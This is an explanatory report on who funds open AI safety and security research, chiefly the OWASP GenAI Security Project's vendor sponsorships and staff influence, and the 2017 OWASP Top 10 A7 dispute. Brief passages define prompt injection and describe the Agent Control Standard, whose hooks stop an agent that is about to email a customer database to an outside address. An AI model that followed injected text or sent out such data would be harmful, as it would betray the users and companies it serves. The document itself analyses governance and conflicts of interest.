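# Who pays for open AI safety and security research: corporate sponsorship, sponsor influence and the alternatives

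## What sponsorship, peer review and public goods mean here

Open AI safety and security research is work on the dangers and weaknesses of artificial intelligence, published for anyone to use for free. It includes lists of common risks, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare their models), reports on what a particular model can do, software tools, and fixes to the open-source programs on which AI systems run. Volunteers, academics and non-profits do much of the work. Companies that sell AI, or products to protect it, pay for a large part, and many of them stand to gain or lose from what the work contains. Those companies have a conflict of interest, which is a stake that could bias a person's or an organisation's judgement, whether or not it does.

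### Why free guidance runs short of money

Economists call a freely licensed security guide a public good because nobody can exclude readers who have not paid, and one reader's use does not leave less for others. These properties make the guide useful but hard to finance.

Suppose a guide to securing AI agents would cost $100,000 to write and would save each of five software firms $40,000. Together the firms would save $200,000, twice the cost, but no firm would pay for the guide alone because it would lose $60,000. If all five split the bill, each pays $20,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead. But if one firm stays out while the other four pay $25,000 each, that firm comes out $40,000 ahead. The guide is still worth paying for if three firms split the bill, at about $33,300 each, but not if only two do, at $50,000 each. So each firm has a reason to hold back and hope that at least three others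 pay, and if three or more hold back, the guide doesn't get written.

Suppose instead that one of the five sells a product that guards against a risk the guide describes, and expects the guide to bring in $120,000 rather than $40,000. That firm will pay for the whole guide and still profit, however many others read it for free. All five are better off than they would be with no guide. But its only funder is the firm with the largest financial stake in its contents, and that firm's extra gain depends on the guide including that risk.

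Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this shortage formally for benchmarks. Society does best by spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar of value. A private producer captures only a share α of that value, between 0 and 1, so it stops when α times the added value equals the added cost. Because α is below 1, it stops too early, and how early depends on how fast the returns fall off. If the guide's total value to the five firms is 20√I, where value and spending I are both in thousands of dollars, the right budget for the group is $100,000. A single ordinary firm, with α at one fifth, would spend $4,000 and produce only a thin guide.

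Unlike most guides, benchmarks also wear out. Models master the easy questions first, after which those questions no longer separate a good model from a better one, and published questions leak into training data. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models passed human performance within eighteen months of its introduction. Somebody therefore has to keep paying for new and harder questions, and the experts who can write them are expensive. In pay data from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, people doing the scarcest and most difficult work earned 35 to 50 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. The figure deserves some caution, because micro1 has an interest in the idea that experts are scarce. Benchmarks are imperfect public goods, since open use partly uses them up. The usual remedy is a holdout set, test questions that the evaluator keeps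 from a model's developer so that scores can be checked independently.

Open-source software shows the same shortage on a much larger scale. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, cites estimates that over 96 percent of codebases contain open-source components, many of which volunteers maintain in their spare time. The 2021 flaw in log4j, a small logging component built into a vast range of programs, made this dependence hard to ignore. Domenech Burin works for the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that pays for such maintenance and so has an interest in stressing the need. *Building a Method* (2026), on how the same agency measures its results, links maintainers' burnout partly to a rising number of AI-generated reports. The evidence is thinner for safety research itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that because the costs come at the start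 and the benefits spill over to rivals, one should "strongly suspect" that companies undersupply exploratory safety research. This is an inference from economic theory, and nobody has measured the gap.

### The forms company money takes

Sponsorship is money that a company gives a project in return for recognition or other listed benefits, without buying the product itself. Projects usually sell it in tiers. For example, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, runs a volunteer project on generative AI, and OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* page lists Gold and Silver levels. Sponsors get their logo on the website and in each document the project produces, along with joint webinars and badges for their own marketing. Membership dues are a yearly fee that a company pays to belong to a foundation or consortium. They often come with a vote or a committee seat, so they can buy a say in how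 the organization spends its budget. A grant pays for a specified piece of work, and the recipient normally keeps control of the result.

Commissioned work is work that a company orders and pays for under a contract, which may give the company ownership of the work or access that others lack. Commissioned reports and benchmarks can still be published free of charge, but readers cannot tell from the published version alone what else the contract grants.

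Much support is given in kind rather than in cash, as model access, computing credits and staff time. In open-source software, staff time is worth far more than all other support. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) reports a survey of 501 organisations in which labour made up 86 percent of the value invested and money 14 percent. Of the money, 57 percent went to contractors, 37 percent to foundations and projects, and 4 percent to individual maintainers. The survey went out through the mailing lists of GitHub and the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, so it over-represents companies that already take part. Still, the proportions matter for tracing influence, because a list of sponsors records payments but leaves out the employee who spends two days a week writing the code or the guide.

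In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and a single administrator distributes it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one for evaluations, on the grounds that philanthropic money has been unpredictable and too small. Pooling weakens the link between a donor and the work it funds, since no recipient depends on a single company's approval. It does less to prevent free riding, because each member faces the same choice as the five firms unless something binds them to contribute. The administrator's position also matters. The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large AI developers, start the fund, which would place it close to the companies under assessment.

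### Two processes called peer review

OWASP (2026) describes its AI security guides as "peer-reviewed, openly licensed resources". The term "peer-reviewed" is fair in its broad sense but misleading in its narrower, more familiar one. *Peer Review Terminology Standardization*, from NISO, the American standards body for publishing and libraries, defines peer review as the evaluation of "academic, scientific, or professional work", which covers a guide that working engineers have read and corrected. But the formal vocabulary that NISO published in 2023 applies to outside review of journal articles, which is what most educated readers take the term to mean.

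In academic peer review, a journal or conference chooses independent scholars to judge a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* describes reviewers as experts who are usually not on the editorial staff. They must declare relationships that might bias them and withdraw if they have a conflict of interest. Under the same rules, the editor can reject a paper at any time before publication, even after accepting it. AI research has similar disclosure rules. The *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, requires every author, reviewer and chair to declare conflicts of interest.

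In community review, volunteer practitioners check drafts through open comment and working groups. For example, OWASP invites anyone to edit the pages of another of its projects, the AI Exchange, to raise an issue or to send suggestions to the project's leaders. Contributors can also apply to join a closed group of authors. The reviewers choose themselves, and some may work for companies whose products the text discusses. Whether they must disclose this depends on each project's rules. The largest difference from journal peer review is that a journal can reject a paper, while a community project publishes its own documents, so its leaders can overrule a critic's objection and publish anyway.

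Academic peer review is still not better for every purpose. ICMJE concedes that its value is "widely debated", and ICMJE's rules keep reviewers' comments confidential unless reviewer and author agree to release them. Outsiders can often read the whole argument over a line in a community guide, which is almost never possible for a journal article. Practitioners who defend systems every day may also catch errors that a scholar would miss, and they can correct a guide the week after it appears. But community review lacks somebody outside the project, with declared interests, who can stop publication. Where vendors fund the project and also supply many of its volunteers, a reader would want that safeguard more than any other.

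### Why companies pay

In the example of the five firms, the motive was a product to sell, but companies have other motives too. The closest study, *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024), examines 43 cases in which companies donated AI software to the Linux Foundation. Osborne sorts the motives into social, economic and technological ones, and separates those of individual employees from those of the organisation. For a company that sponsors a security guide, a social motive would be a good reputation among engineers, an economic motive would be lower costs or higher sales, and a technological motive would be a standard that matches its own technology.

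Sixteen people answered Osborne's questionnaire, and all of them named attracting new contributors as a reason for the donation. Wider adoption of the software was a reason for 88 percent, open governance for 81 percent, reputation for 75 percent, faster innovation for 69 percent and influence on industry standards for 63 percent. Open governance means that control passes from one company to a shared body. This is consistent with commercial aims as well as generosity, because rivals hesitate to build on code that a competitor controls.

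Sixteen replies is a small sample, and each percentage differs from the next by only one or two people. People also tend to give creditable reasons when a researcher asks. Osborne was a Linux Foundation contractor, although public money funded the study. Donating code also differs from paying for a guide or a test, because new contributors can improve a donated program but are less useful to the sponsor of a benchmark. The motives of adoption, reputation and standards apply more easily to guides and tests. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) adds a motive that somewhat weakens the free-rider argument. Firms learn by contributing, which gives them an advantage over firms that merely use the result. In the example, taking part raises a firm's private gain above the $40,000 that everyone gets, though perhaps not above the cost.

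### Where a funder can affect the work

A company with any of these motives may leave the research alone. If it does interfere, it can do so at five points: the choice of topic, access to material, drafting, permission to publish, and presentation to readers. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from medicine, because researchers there can compare a trial's protocol, the plan written beforehand, with the resulting paper. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 sources and identified eight industries, including tobacco and pharmaceuticals, that had repeatedly tried to influence science. Its sources mostly cover known cases of interference, so the review describes the methods but doesn't show how common they are.

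Sponsor influence is hardest to detect in the choice of topic, since every finding may be true. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* recounts how the sugar industry, according to its internal documents from 1959 to 1971, drew attention away from eating less sugar by paying for research into a vaccine against tooth decay and enzymes that break up plaque. Esposito and Zhang model a similar influence on benchmarks, where a firm can spend effort to raise the weight of test items that favour it. The firm gains more from this effort as more money or regulation depends on the scores and as the design process becomes easier to sway. They think firms are more likely to influence selection than weighting, including which abilities the benchmark covers, which failures it leaves out, and when its owner retires an item.

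Access to material matters more in AI than in most fields because what researchers study is often on the developer's own computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine a model and in what form, and that many rigorous audits require more than typing in questions and reading the answers. Researchers who probe without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats this as real access that still depends on the goodwill of a few firms. Developers can therefore have influence even over evaluators they don't pay.

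Drafting here means writing the text or commenting on it before others see it. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* covers 69 drug and device trials. The sponsor or its contractor helped coordinate the writing in 24 of them and was not involved in 10; for the other 35, the documents didn't show whether it was involved. In AI security, OWASP openly lists taking part in the development of guidelines as a benefit of sponsoring its AI Exchange. Volunteers can do the same for free, so paying may get a sponsor little more than a friendlier reception, but the offer still links payment to authorship.

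Sponsors have varying degrees of control over publication. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* distinguishes a right to forbid publication, a right to review and comment, and no constraint. The wording in trial protocols was so vague that the researchers merged the first two categories. The strongest forms amount to publication approval, a right to review a text and require changes before it appears. According to *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, 91 percent of the fully industry-sponsored trials in its sample limited the investigators' right to publish in some way, and in 31 percent of all the trials it covered the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. These figures do not show how often sponsors used their rights, or whether sponsored results favour the sponsor, which researchers have measured directly.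 Published papers do not always disclose these rights. In one of the 69 trials, the protocol required the sponsor's approval of the manuscript, but the paper stated that the sponsor had taken no part in writing it.

Presentation to readers begins once the text is final. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that benchmark scores reach buyers through leaderboards and news coverage, and that buyers use them as stand-ins for abilities they cannot check themselves. A funder that writes the press release or picks the headline figure can therefore shape what most people learn without changing the data. Logos are a milder form of influence. OWASP maintains that sponsorship "does not impact project governance", which may well be true, but a security vendor's logo in a neutral guide still lends the vendor some of the guide's authority, as well as telling readers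 who paid.

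## The OWASP GenAI Security Project: security vendors pay for free guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has been a US foundation since 2004 and gives away all its guidance and tools. According to OWASP's *Global Board* page, its members elect seven directors for two-year terms. The foundation's best-known publication, the OWASP Top 10, lists the most serious security risks in web applications. Volunteers revise it every few years.

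By OWASP's account, a small group of security professionals started a similar list in May 2023 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When OWASP (2024) released the second edition in November 2024, the project had more than 5,500 members and support from over 110 companies. It became the GenAI Security Project in early 2025, and that December it published a separate list for AI agents, which take actions with software tools as well as producing text. The third edition of the original list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, came out in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) reported over 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. OWASP also put the project's membership at more than 30,000, but that figure counts members on LinkedIn, where joining takes one click.

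### How an edition is made

Volunteers write the guidance. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone may join a working group, comment on a draft or propose a change. Most proposals pass by "lazy consensus", meaning the project assumes agreement if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. Unresolved objections go to the initiative's leader, then to a core management team, and finally to the project's own board of directors. Anyone may give an opinion in a vote, but only initiative leaders, core team members and directors cast binding votes.

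New directors need the votes of a majority of the existing directors and core team, so people gain authority by contributing for a long time and impressing those who already have it. OWASP calls this model meritocratic. Sponsors cannot buy a seat, but the model favours people who can put in many hours, especially those whose employers pay for their time.

The leader of an initiative can also appoint outside experts to review its work. For the agent list, OWASP (2025) used a review board that included people from NIST (the US standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute (a British centre for AI research). These bodies don't sell security products, so the board responds well to the concern that vendors only review each other. But the governance rules only let a review board give feedback on drafts and help validate them, not block them.

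For the 2025 edition, contributors settled the list through brainstorming, voting and feedback from people who defend LLM applications. The 2026 team also checked contributors' judgement against incident records. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, described the method to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

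Suppose each risk gets one score from 0 to 10 from the voters and another from the incident records. Under these weights, one extra point from the voters counts as much as three from the records. A risk that voters rate at 10 but that never appears in the records ends up with 7.5, and ranks above a risk that voters rate at 6 and that tops the records, which ends up with 7. The project's leaders defended the weighting by arguing that a single noisy year of data should not override the collective judgement of practitioners, which is reasonable given how patchy public incident records are.

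The weighting matters most for first place. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a model makes it behave in ways the developer did not intend, tops the list for the third time. On incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, and the risk also deserves a high rank on technical grounds, because an LLM receives its instructions and any outside data through the same channel and nobody has found a dependable way to separate them. But OWASP's explanation could equally be used to justify a high rank for any risk that voters fear and the records don't support. Several of the project's sponsors sell protection against prompt injection, so a breakdown of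 the votes by type of employer would be useful.

The incident data probably did affect the lower rankings. Misinformation, which includes confident wrong answers from a model, rose from ninth to seventh. One security engineer told ReversingLabs that teams had not ranked it highly but that it appeared often in the records.

### What sponsors pay and what they get

The project began selling sponsorships in November 2024, about eighteen months after it started. OWASP said it needed them because the foundation gives the project only limited operational resources. All eleven of the first sponsors sold security products or services. They ranged from Palo Alto Networks, one of the industry's largest companies, to AI security startups such as Lakera and HiddenLayer. OWASP (2025) announced nine more sponsors in April 2025, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Fujitsu joined in 2026. Security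 vendors still make up the large majority of sponsors.

The annual price, as set out on OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* form, depends on the tier and the size of the company:

| Company | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Startup with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

These are small sums for a security company, and even the top price is well below an engineer's salary. Besides the logos, joint webinars and badges, OWASP offers sponsors their own page, discounts on sponsoring events and access to the project's media partners. All of these benefits are publicity. The logo in every document is probably worth the most, since the guides circulate for years among the people who choose security products.

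If another company buys a sponsor, the fee rises to match the size of the resulting company, and the controlling company has 60 days to report the change and pay the difference. A Silver startup bought by a large company would go from paying $7,500 to $15,000. Sponsors cannot move down a level. Such acquisitions are common in the industry. By March 2026, OWASP could name five "sponsor alumni" that larger companies had bought, among them Lakera, now part of Check Point, and Prompt Security, now part of SentinelOne. These purchases suggest that the sponsors were in a fast-growing business where publicity was worth paying for. They are weaker evidence for OWASP's own interpretation, which was that they showed how much its frameworks had shaped the market.

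Sponsorship money pays for operations, outreach, education and some research, such as gathering data and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Anyone who proposes a new initiative is supposed to include a version that costs nothing, so in principle the project can produce its guides without waiting for a sponsor. The project's directors approve the budget.

The number of sponsors has also become a measure of the project's success. In February 2025 OWASP was considering the project for flagship status, which marks strategic importance within the foundation. *Flagship status for two AI projects* (Springett, 2025) began an email thread on the decision. In that thread the project's co-chair, Scott Clinton, offered an updated business review and mentioned five new sponsors before the figures for membership and downloads. The project received the status the next month.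 Nothing in the thread suggests that the sponsors decided the matter, but a project leader who reports sponsor numbers has a reason to keep sponsors content.

### An estimate of the yearly income

OWASP's sponsor lists and announcements allow a rough estimate of the programme's income. In June 2026 OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page named seven companies: ByteDance, HiddenLayer, Mend.io, Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Straiker and Trend Micro. The page's descriptions gave no tiers, but all seven are probably Gold sponsors, because Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* describes the company as one and none of the seven was among the nine companies on OWASP's Silver page in May. F5 and WitnessAI joined at the Gold level in September, which would make nine Gold sponsors.

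Three of the nine Silver companies (SPLX, Lakera and Prompt Security) are among the "alumni". Evoke Security and Mondoo joined in September, which brings the number of Silver sponsors, excluding alumni, to eight. Another five companies (Capsule, Fujitsu, NeuralTrust, Starseer and Tellus Digital) became sponsors in March 2026 but appear on neither list, so their tier is unknown.

| Tier | Sponsors | Lowest income | Highest income |
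|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9 | $202,500 | $315,000 |
| Silver | 8 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Unknown | 5 | $37,500 | $175,000 |
| Total | 22 | $300,000 | $610,000 |

The figures are lowest if every sponsor pays the startup price and the five sponsors whose level is unknown are Silver, and highest if every sponsor is a large company and those five are Gold. Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro, ByteDance and F5 each employ thousands of people, so at Gold level they owe the full $35,000, which raises the minimum by $50,000. The likely range is therefore $350,000 to $610,000 a year, and the total is probably in the lower half because many of the sponsors are startups. It would be lower if some sponsors have left since OWASP last updated its lists, and higher if the lists omit others.

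On these figures, no sponsor provides more than a tenth of the project's income, so it could afford to lose any one of them in a dispute over a guide's wording. It would find it much harder to offend security vendors as a group, for example by concluding that a whole class of their products does not work.

The volunteers' time may be worth more than the sponsorships. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the 2026 list. The hours they worked are a guess, but if 300 people gave 20 hours each, at $100 an hour, their labour would be worth $600,000, about as much as the highest estimate of a year's sponsorship. An employer that pays the project nothing but lets its staff work on the guides may be giving more than a Gold sponsor.

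### Sponsors' staff and the neutrality rule

OWASP says it designed the sponsorship programme to protect the project's neutrality, and that sponsorship does not affect how the project is run. The governance rules partly support the second claim, because they give sponsors no vote or seat. But they do not bar sponsors' employees from roles that carry votes.

Many of those employees help to write the guidance. When Fujitsu, NeuralTrust, Capsule and Straiker became sponsors in March 2026, each mentioned its contributions to the project. A research head at Fujitsu said the company also uses the project's material to develop its own products for scanning AI agents and LLMs. Wilson, who founded the LLM list and sits on the project's board, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. None of this is hidden, and much of it is unavoidable because many of the people who know most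 about attacks on AI systems work for companies that sell defences. A guide written without them would be worse. OWASP also promises to name contributors and reviewers in the documents they worked on.

OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) protects the foundation's contracts better than its published guidance. It requires everyone who takes part in OWASP's activities to declare any conflict, including an apparent one, and to withdraw from related discussions and decisions. Taken literally, this would stop an employee of a company that sells protection against prompt injection from discussing where prompt injection belongs on the Top 10 list. A project with so many vendor staff could hardly work that way. The policy's detailed procedures are much narrower. They apply to directors, officers, employees and members of committees with board powers, and mainly concern deals from which such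 a person might profit. They do not cover a volunteer who drafts a Top 10 entry.

### The directory of vendors' products

The project also publishes a directory of security products, and OWASP's charter for the project lists keeping it up to date as an objective. There is little sign that the directory favours sponsors, although favouritism would be easiest to see there. Vendors fill in a form to list a product. The project checks the entry for accuracy and rejects any description that mentions competing products. OWASP's instructions for vendors don't mention a fee.

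OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* lists both sponsors, such as F5, Trend Micro and NeuralTrust, and companies that appear on none of the sponsor lists, such as Veza, Lumia Security and Promptfoo, whose testing tool is open source. NeuralTrust has at least four entries, and ForceAI Security, which is not on the sponsor lists, has at least three. Companies therefore do not seem to have to pay to be listed, even several times.

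The directory creates a different conflict, which affects both sponsors and other vendors. Many entries include the codes of the Top 10 risks that the product is supposed to address. NeuralTrust's firewall for agents is listed under nine of the ten agent risks, and a product from Apex Security AI is listed under all ten LLM risks. Checking a form for accuracy doesn't test whether a product stops an attack, and OWASP states that a listing is not an endorsement. But vendors can still use any risk in the Top 10 to advertise their products, which gives them a commercial interest in what the list includes. The same interest was at issue in the disputed 2017 draft of OWASP's web list.

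The project's guide to choosing an AI red teaming supplier raises a similar difficulty. F5, a Gold sponsor, sells this service. The guide may be fair, but a buyer using it to compare F5 with a rival would want to know who drafted the criteria.

### Who donated the Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard is a technical specification for stopping an AI agent before it does damage. The software that runs the agent pauses at points called "hooks", such as before the agent calls a tool, stores a memory or runs code. A separate program then checks the planned action against the company's policy and allows, denies or modifies the action. If an agent were about to email a customer database to an outside address, the software would pause before that tool call, and the policy program could block the email or remove the attachment.

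OWASP announced in September 2026 that the project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, but did not name the donor. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page describes it only as "now part of" the project. Judging by the Agent Control Standard initiative's launch announcement in May 2026, the donor was probably Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, or a group that Zenity led. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, co-created the standard, and he and Rock Lambros, Zenity's director of AI standards, were among those coordinating the work. Other vendors also took part. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, counts Pillar Security among the founding contributors and describes how Pillar is adopting the standard in its own platform.

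Zenity, which donated the standard, is probably not a paying sponsor. None of the sponsor lists and announcements used for the income estimate place it at a paid tier. In September, OWASP printed a statement from Bargury under a heading for "Project Sponsors and Supporters", but a supporter doesn't have to pay.

Yet few companies have had a larger part in the guidance than Zenity. Zenity says its employee Keren Katz co-led the Top 10 for agents, Bargury co-leads a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and Lambros belongs to the core team of the agent security initiative. Cyber Security News names Lambros and Wilson as the leaders of the 2026 LLM list. In that edition, "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. The term means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, and it is perhaps the listed risk closest to Zenity's business.

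The rise has good reasons unrelated to Zenity, mainly that companies now let agents act on their own far more than they did in 2024. Bargury described excessive agency as the risk on which expert opinion and the incident records match most clearly. If that is right, the data support the ranking, but Bargury is an interested party. The rule that sponsorship does not affect governance is irrelevant here, because Zenity's influence came from its employees' work.

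In a post on standards work, Zenity says openly that contributing to OWASP and similar bodies gives a vendor's guidance weight with buyers. It advises buyers to ask every vendor what it has contributed, and invites them to see how Zenity's own platform matches the OWASP list. Zenity wrote the post because it had decided to sponsor the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body in which each sponsor has an equal vote on official publications. A sponsor's fee therefore buys formal influence at the Coalition, whereas at the GenAI Security Project it buys publicity, and companies gain influence by contributing staff time.

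The standard's backers deny that one vendor controls it. They say no single company "owns, controls or commercially gates" it, and they published it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including Zenity's competitors, use and change it. A shared set of hooks should also make it easier for buyers to change suppliers. But it also helps the vendors who designed it, because their products can then work with many agent systems through one interface. OWASP could answer the remaining question by naming the donor.

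### The AI Exchange and OWASP's corporate partners

OWASP has another AI security project, the AI Exchange, whose sponsorship terms differ in an important way. Rob van der Veer, now chief AI officer at the consultancy Software Improvement Group, founded the Exchange in 2022. It offers over 200 pages of advice on protecting AI systems. According to OWASP, van der Veer also works on international AI security standards and on the European standards linked to the EU's AI Act. Text from the Exchange could therefore end up in documents that companies have to follow, which makes a say in its drafting more valuable.

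The Exchange lists three sponsors: Straiker at Gold level, which also sponsors the GenAI project, and Casco and AI Security Academy at Silver. The GenAI Security Project offers sponsors publicity. On its sponsor page for the Exchange, OWASP also offers them a part in developing guidelines, which volunteers get for free. It offers them a part in developing standards and regulations too, and invites them to contribute to the project's findings on threats and controls.

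The foundation uses similar language. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* page lists company-wide tiers at $5,000, $15,000 and $25,000 a year, with lower prices for some regions and startups. Under the heading "Shape Industry Standards", OWASP encourages partners to influence the future of application security by contributing to projects such as the OWASP Top 10. The benefits listed under each tier are mostly logos, event discounts and social media posts, and none is a vote on a document. OWASP can fairly say that partners gain influence by contributing, as anyone can, but it is using that influence to sell partnerships.

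## The 2017 OWASP Top 10 draft: a vendor's product category enters the list

In April 2017 OWASP published a draft of the next edition of its original Top 10 list of web application risks. The draft had a new entry at number seven, "Insufficient Attack Protection" (A7). Jeff Williams and Dave Wichers wrote the draft. Williams was co-founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold a product that met the new entry's requirement. Wichers's company, Aspect Security, was a customer of Contrast, according to the trade site TechBeacon.

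A risk's inclusion in the OWASP Top 10 can be valuable to companies that sell a remedy for it. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, and the US Federal Trade Commission both cite the list. Many vendors also use its categories to label the flaws their tools find.

### What the entry asked for

Williams and Wichers (2017) wrote in *OWASP Top 10* that most applications lack even a basic ability to detect and respond to attacks. A typical website rejects a suspicious input but lets the sender retry without limit. An application with attack protection would detect inputs that no ordinary user could produce, log them, and perhaps block the account or address they came from. Developers who could not fix a serious flaw within a day were supposed to filter out attacks on it until they could.

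The draft listed a few ways to do this. A web application firewall sits in front of an application and filters incoming traffic. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) works inside the application, where it can detect what the code is about to do with an input. AppSensor is a free OWASP project that helps developers build detection into their own code. The draft did not require anyone to buy a product from Contrast or any other vendor.

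Williams was less even-handed on his company's website. In Contrast Security's *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10* (2017), he called A7 a "new requirement", wrote that web application firewalls had been ineffective, and promoted Contrast Protect, the company's RASP product, as the solution. He also recommended Contrast's products for the draft's other new entry, on underprotected APIs (interfaces that programs use to exchange data). A reader of both the draft and the post would have concluded that RASP was the product to buy.

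### Whether a missing defence is a vulnerability

Some of the objections to A7 would have applied no matter who wrote it. Most entries on the list describe a flaw that an attacker can use, such as an injection flaw that lets an attacker pass commands to a database through a search box. The lack of a firewall gives an attacker nothing to use. Suppose one online shop has no injection flaw and no attack detection, while another has an injection flaw behind a firewall. An attacker could probe the first shop and get nothing, but one input that got past the firewall would expose the second shop's customer records. Under the draft, each shop would have had one of the ten most critical risks.

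Security Innovation, a security company, objected that A7 also duplicated other entries. A login page that allows unlimited password guesses already falls under the entries for authentication or configuration problems, and an unpatched application falls under the one for components with known flaws. John Steven of Synopsys, which sells security testing, doubted that the remedy worked. Steven's previous firm had tested thousands of web applications a month, many of them behind firewalls, and Steven told TechBeacon that the firewalls were "100% ineffective" at blocking attacks. That figure is hard to believe, but if it is even roughly right, a company could have satisfied A7 with a firewall without becoming much safer.

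The evidence for the entry was also weak. Williams and Wichers wrote that their data showed most applications lacked attack protection. Those data came from firms that count the flaws they find, but the security blogger raesene (2017) pointed out in *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* that scanning tools don't report a finding when nobody blocks them during a test.

Williams later gave a different justification, that the list had always included a few risks that experts saw coming. The best precedent is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Andrew van der Stock added it to the 2007 edition with no data, although nearly every application had the flaw. When OWASP (2017) released the final list, it reported that fewer than 5 percent of applications still had it. So expert judgement can be right before the data exist.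 But request forgery is a flaw in the application itself, and most developers now avoid it at no cost because common frameworks include the defence.

Raesene thought the idea behind A7 was a good one. Many applications already lock an account after several wrong passwords, and developers could extend the principle. For example, someone who submits a sixth option from a menu of five is almost certainly tampering with the form. Raesene also answered the main objection by noting that the title page describes the Top 10 as a list of risks, and a risk need not be a vulnerability. The reply is fair, and the example of the two shops damages A7 less than it seems to, because no owner can be sure that their shop is free of flaws. Attack detection was good advice but a poor Top 10 entry, mainly because testers had no agreed way to establish whether an application had enough of it.

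### The argument over motive

James Kettle, head of research at PortSwigger, which makes web security testing tools, saw a fair amount of evidence that A7 was "a cynical attempt by a company to sell more of their products". The blogger juerkkil (2017) wrote that Contrast had got the item onto the list by lobbying, but Williams had no need to lobby because he was one of the two people writing the list.

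The 2013 edition had already raised similar suspicions when it added an entry on components with known vulnerabilities. The OWASP wiki's *Issues Concerning The OWASP Top Ten 2013*, a page that gives one individual's opinion, lists complaints that Aspect had done paid research for Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing such components. It also lists a complaint that Aspect had hosted a meeting to promote Sonatype and the entry before the edition was final.

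A more serious precedent came in 2015 with the OWASP Benchmark, a set of test cases for scoring security tools. OWASP listed Wichers as its leader. Contrast Security's *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (2015) advertised a score of 92 percent for the company's own product, against 33 percent for the best commercial tool of a rival type. That December, OWASP's board moved the Benchmark back to the lowest project level. OWASP (2016) explained that the board was "not comfortable" with how the Benchmark had been used to promote a vendor's tool. OWASP did not name the vendor, but the description fits Contrast's campaign. The board also ordered new criteria to make every project independent of vendors.

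Williams answered the critics in *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* (2017). He wrote that the draft was only a proposal and that anyone could contribute data or comments. He also argued that more than twenty vendors sold RASP, that free alternatives existed, and that Contrast gained far more from long-standing entries such as SQL injection than from A7. The last point is plausible, but those entries were already on the list, so the commercial question was what A7 would add. Contrast would have shared that benefit with the other vendors, but its own share could still have been large.

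Williams also suggested that people who make a living by attacking applications might dislike the idea of blocking attacks. Kettle and Steven worked for companies that sell testing, so they had a commercial interest in the dispute, as did A7's supporters. Stephen Gates, for example, who told TechBeacon that firewalls were "simply required today", worked for Zenedge, a seller of cloud-based security. Mic Whitehorn-Gillam, a consultant at the testing firm Secure Ideas, found the allegation unsettling but did not think the evidence proved it.

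Waratek was the most persuasive critic of A7 because it asked OWASP to remove the entry even though it also sold RASP and expected that it could benefit. It competed with Contrast, so it may also have disliked seeing a rival write the standard. Waratek argued that lacking a particular product is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, and that the advice would fit better in OWASP's separate list of security controls. It added that vendors should contribute data and insight but should not lead a project from which they appear to benefit.

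Whitehorn-Gillam was right that nobody had proved a commercial motive. By his own account, Williams had taught and spoken about attack detection for at least fifteen years, and he may have both believed in A7 and expected to profit from it. But he had a conflict of interest whatever his motives, and Waratek's proposal would have removed it without anyone having to establish what they were.

### Why rules about sponsors would not have helped

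Contrast and Waratek both paid to be Premier Corporate Members of OWASP. OWASP (2015) welcomed Contrast in January 2015, and Waratek (2016) joined in October 2016. They sold the same kind of product, but only Contrast had an executive writing the Top 10. Even a strict ban on favours to sponsors would not have stopped Williams from drafting A7, because his influence came from being an author. He had written the first edition, and OWASP leaves major decisions to a project's leaders.

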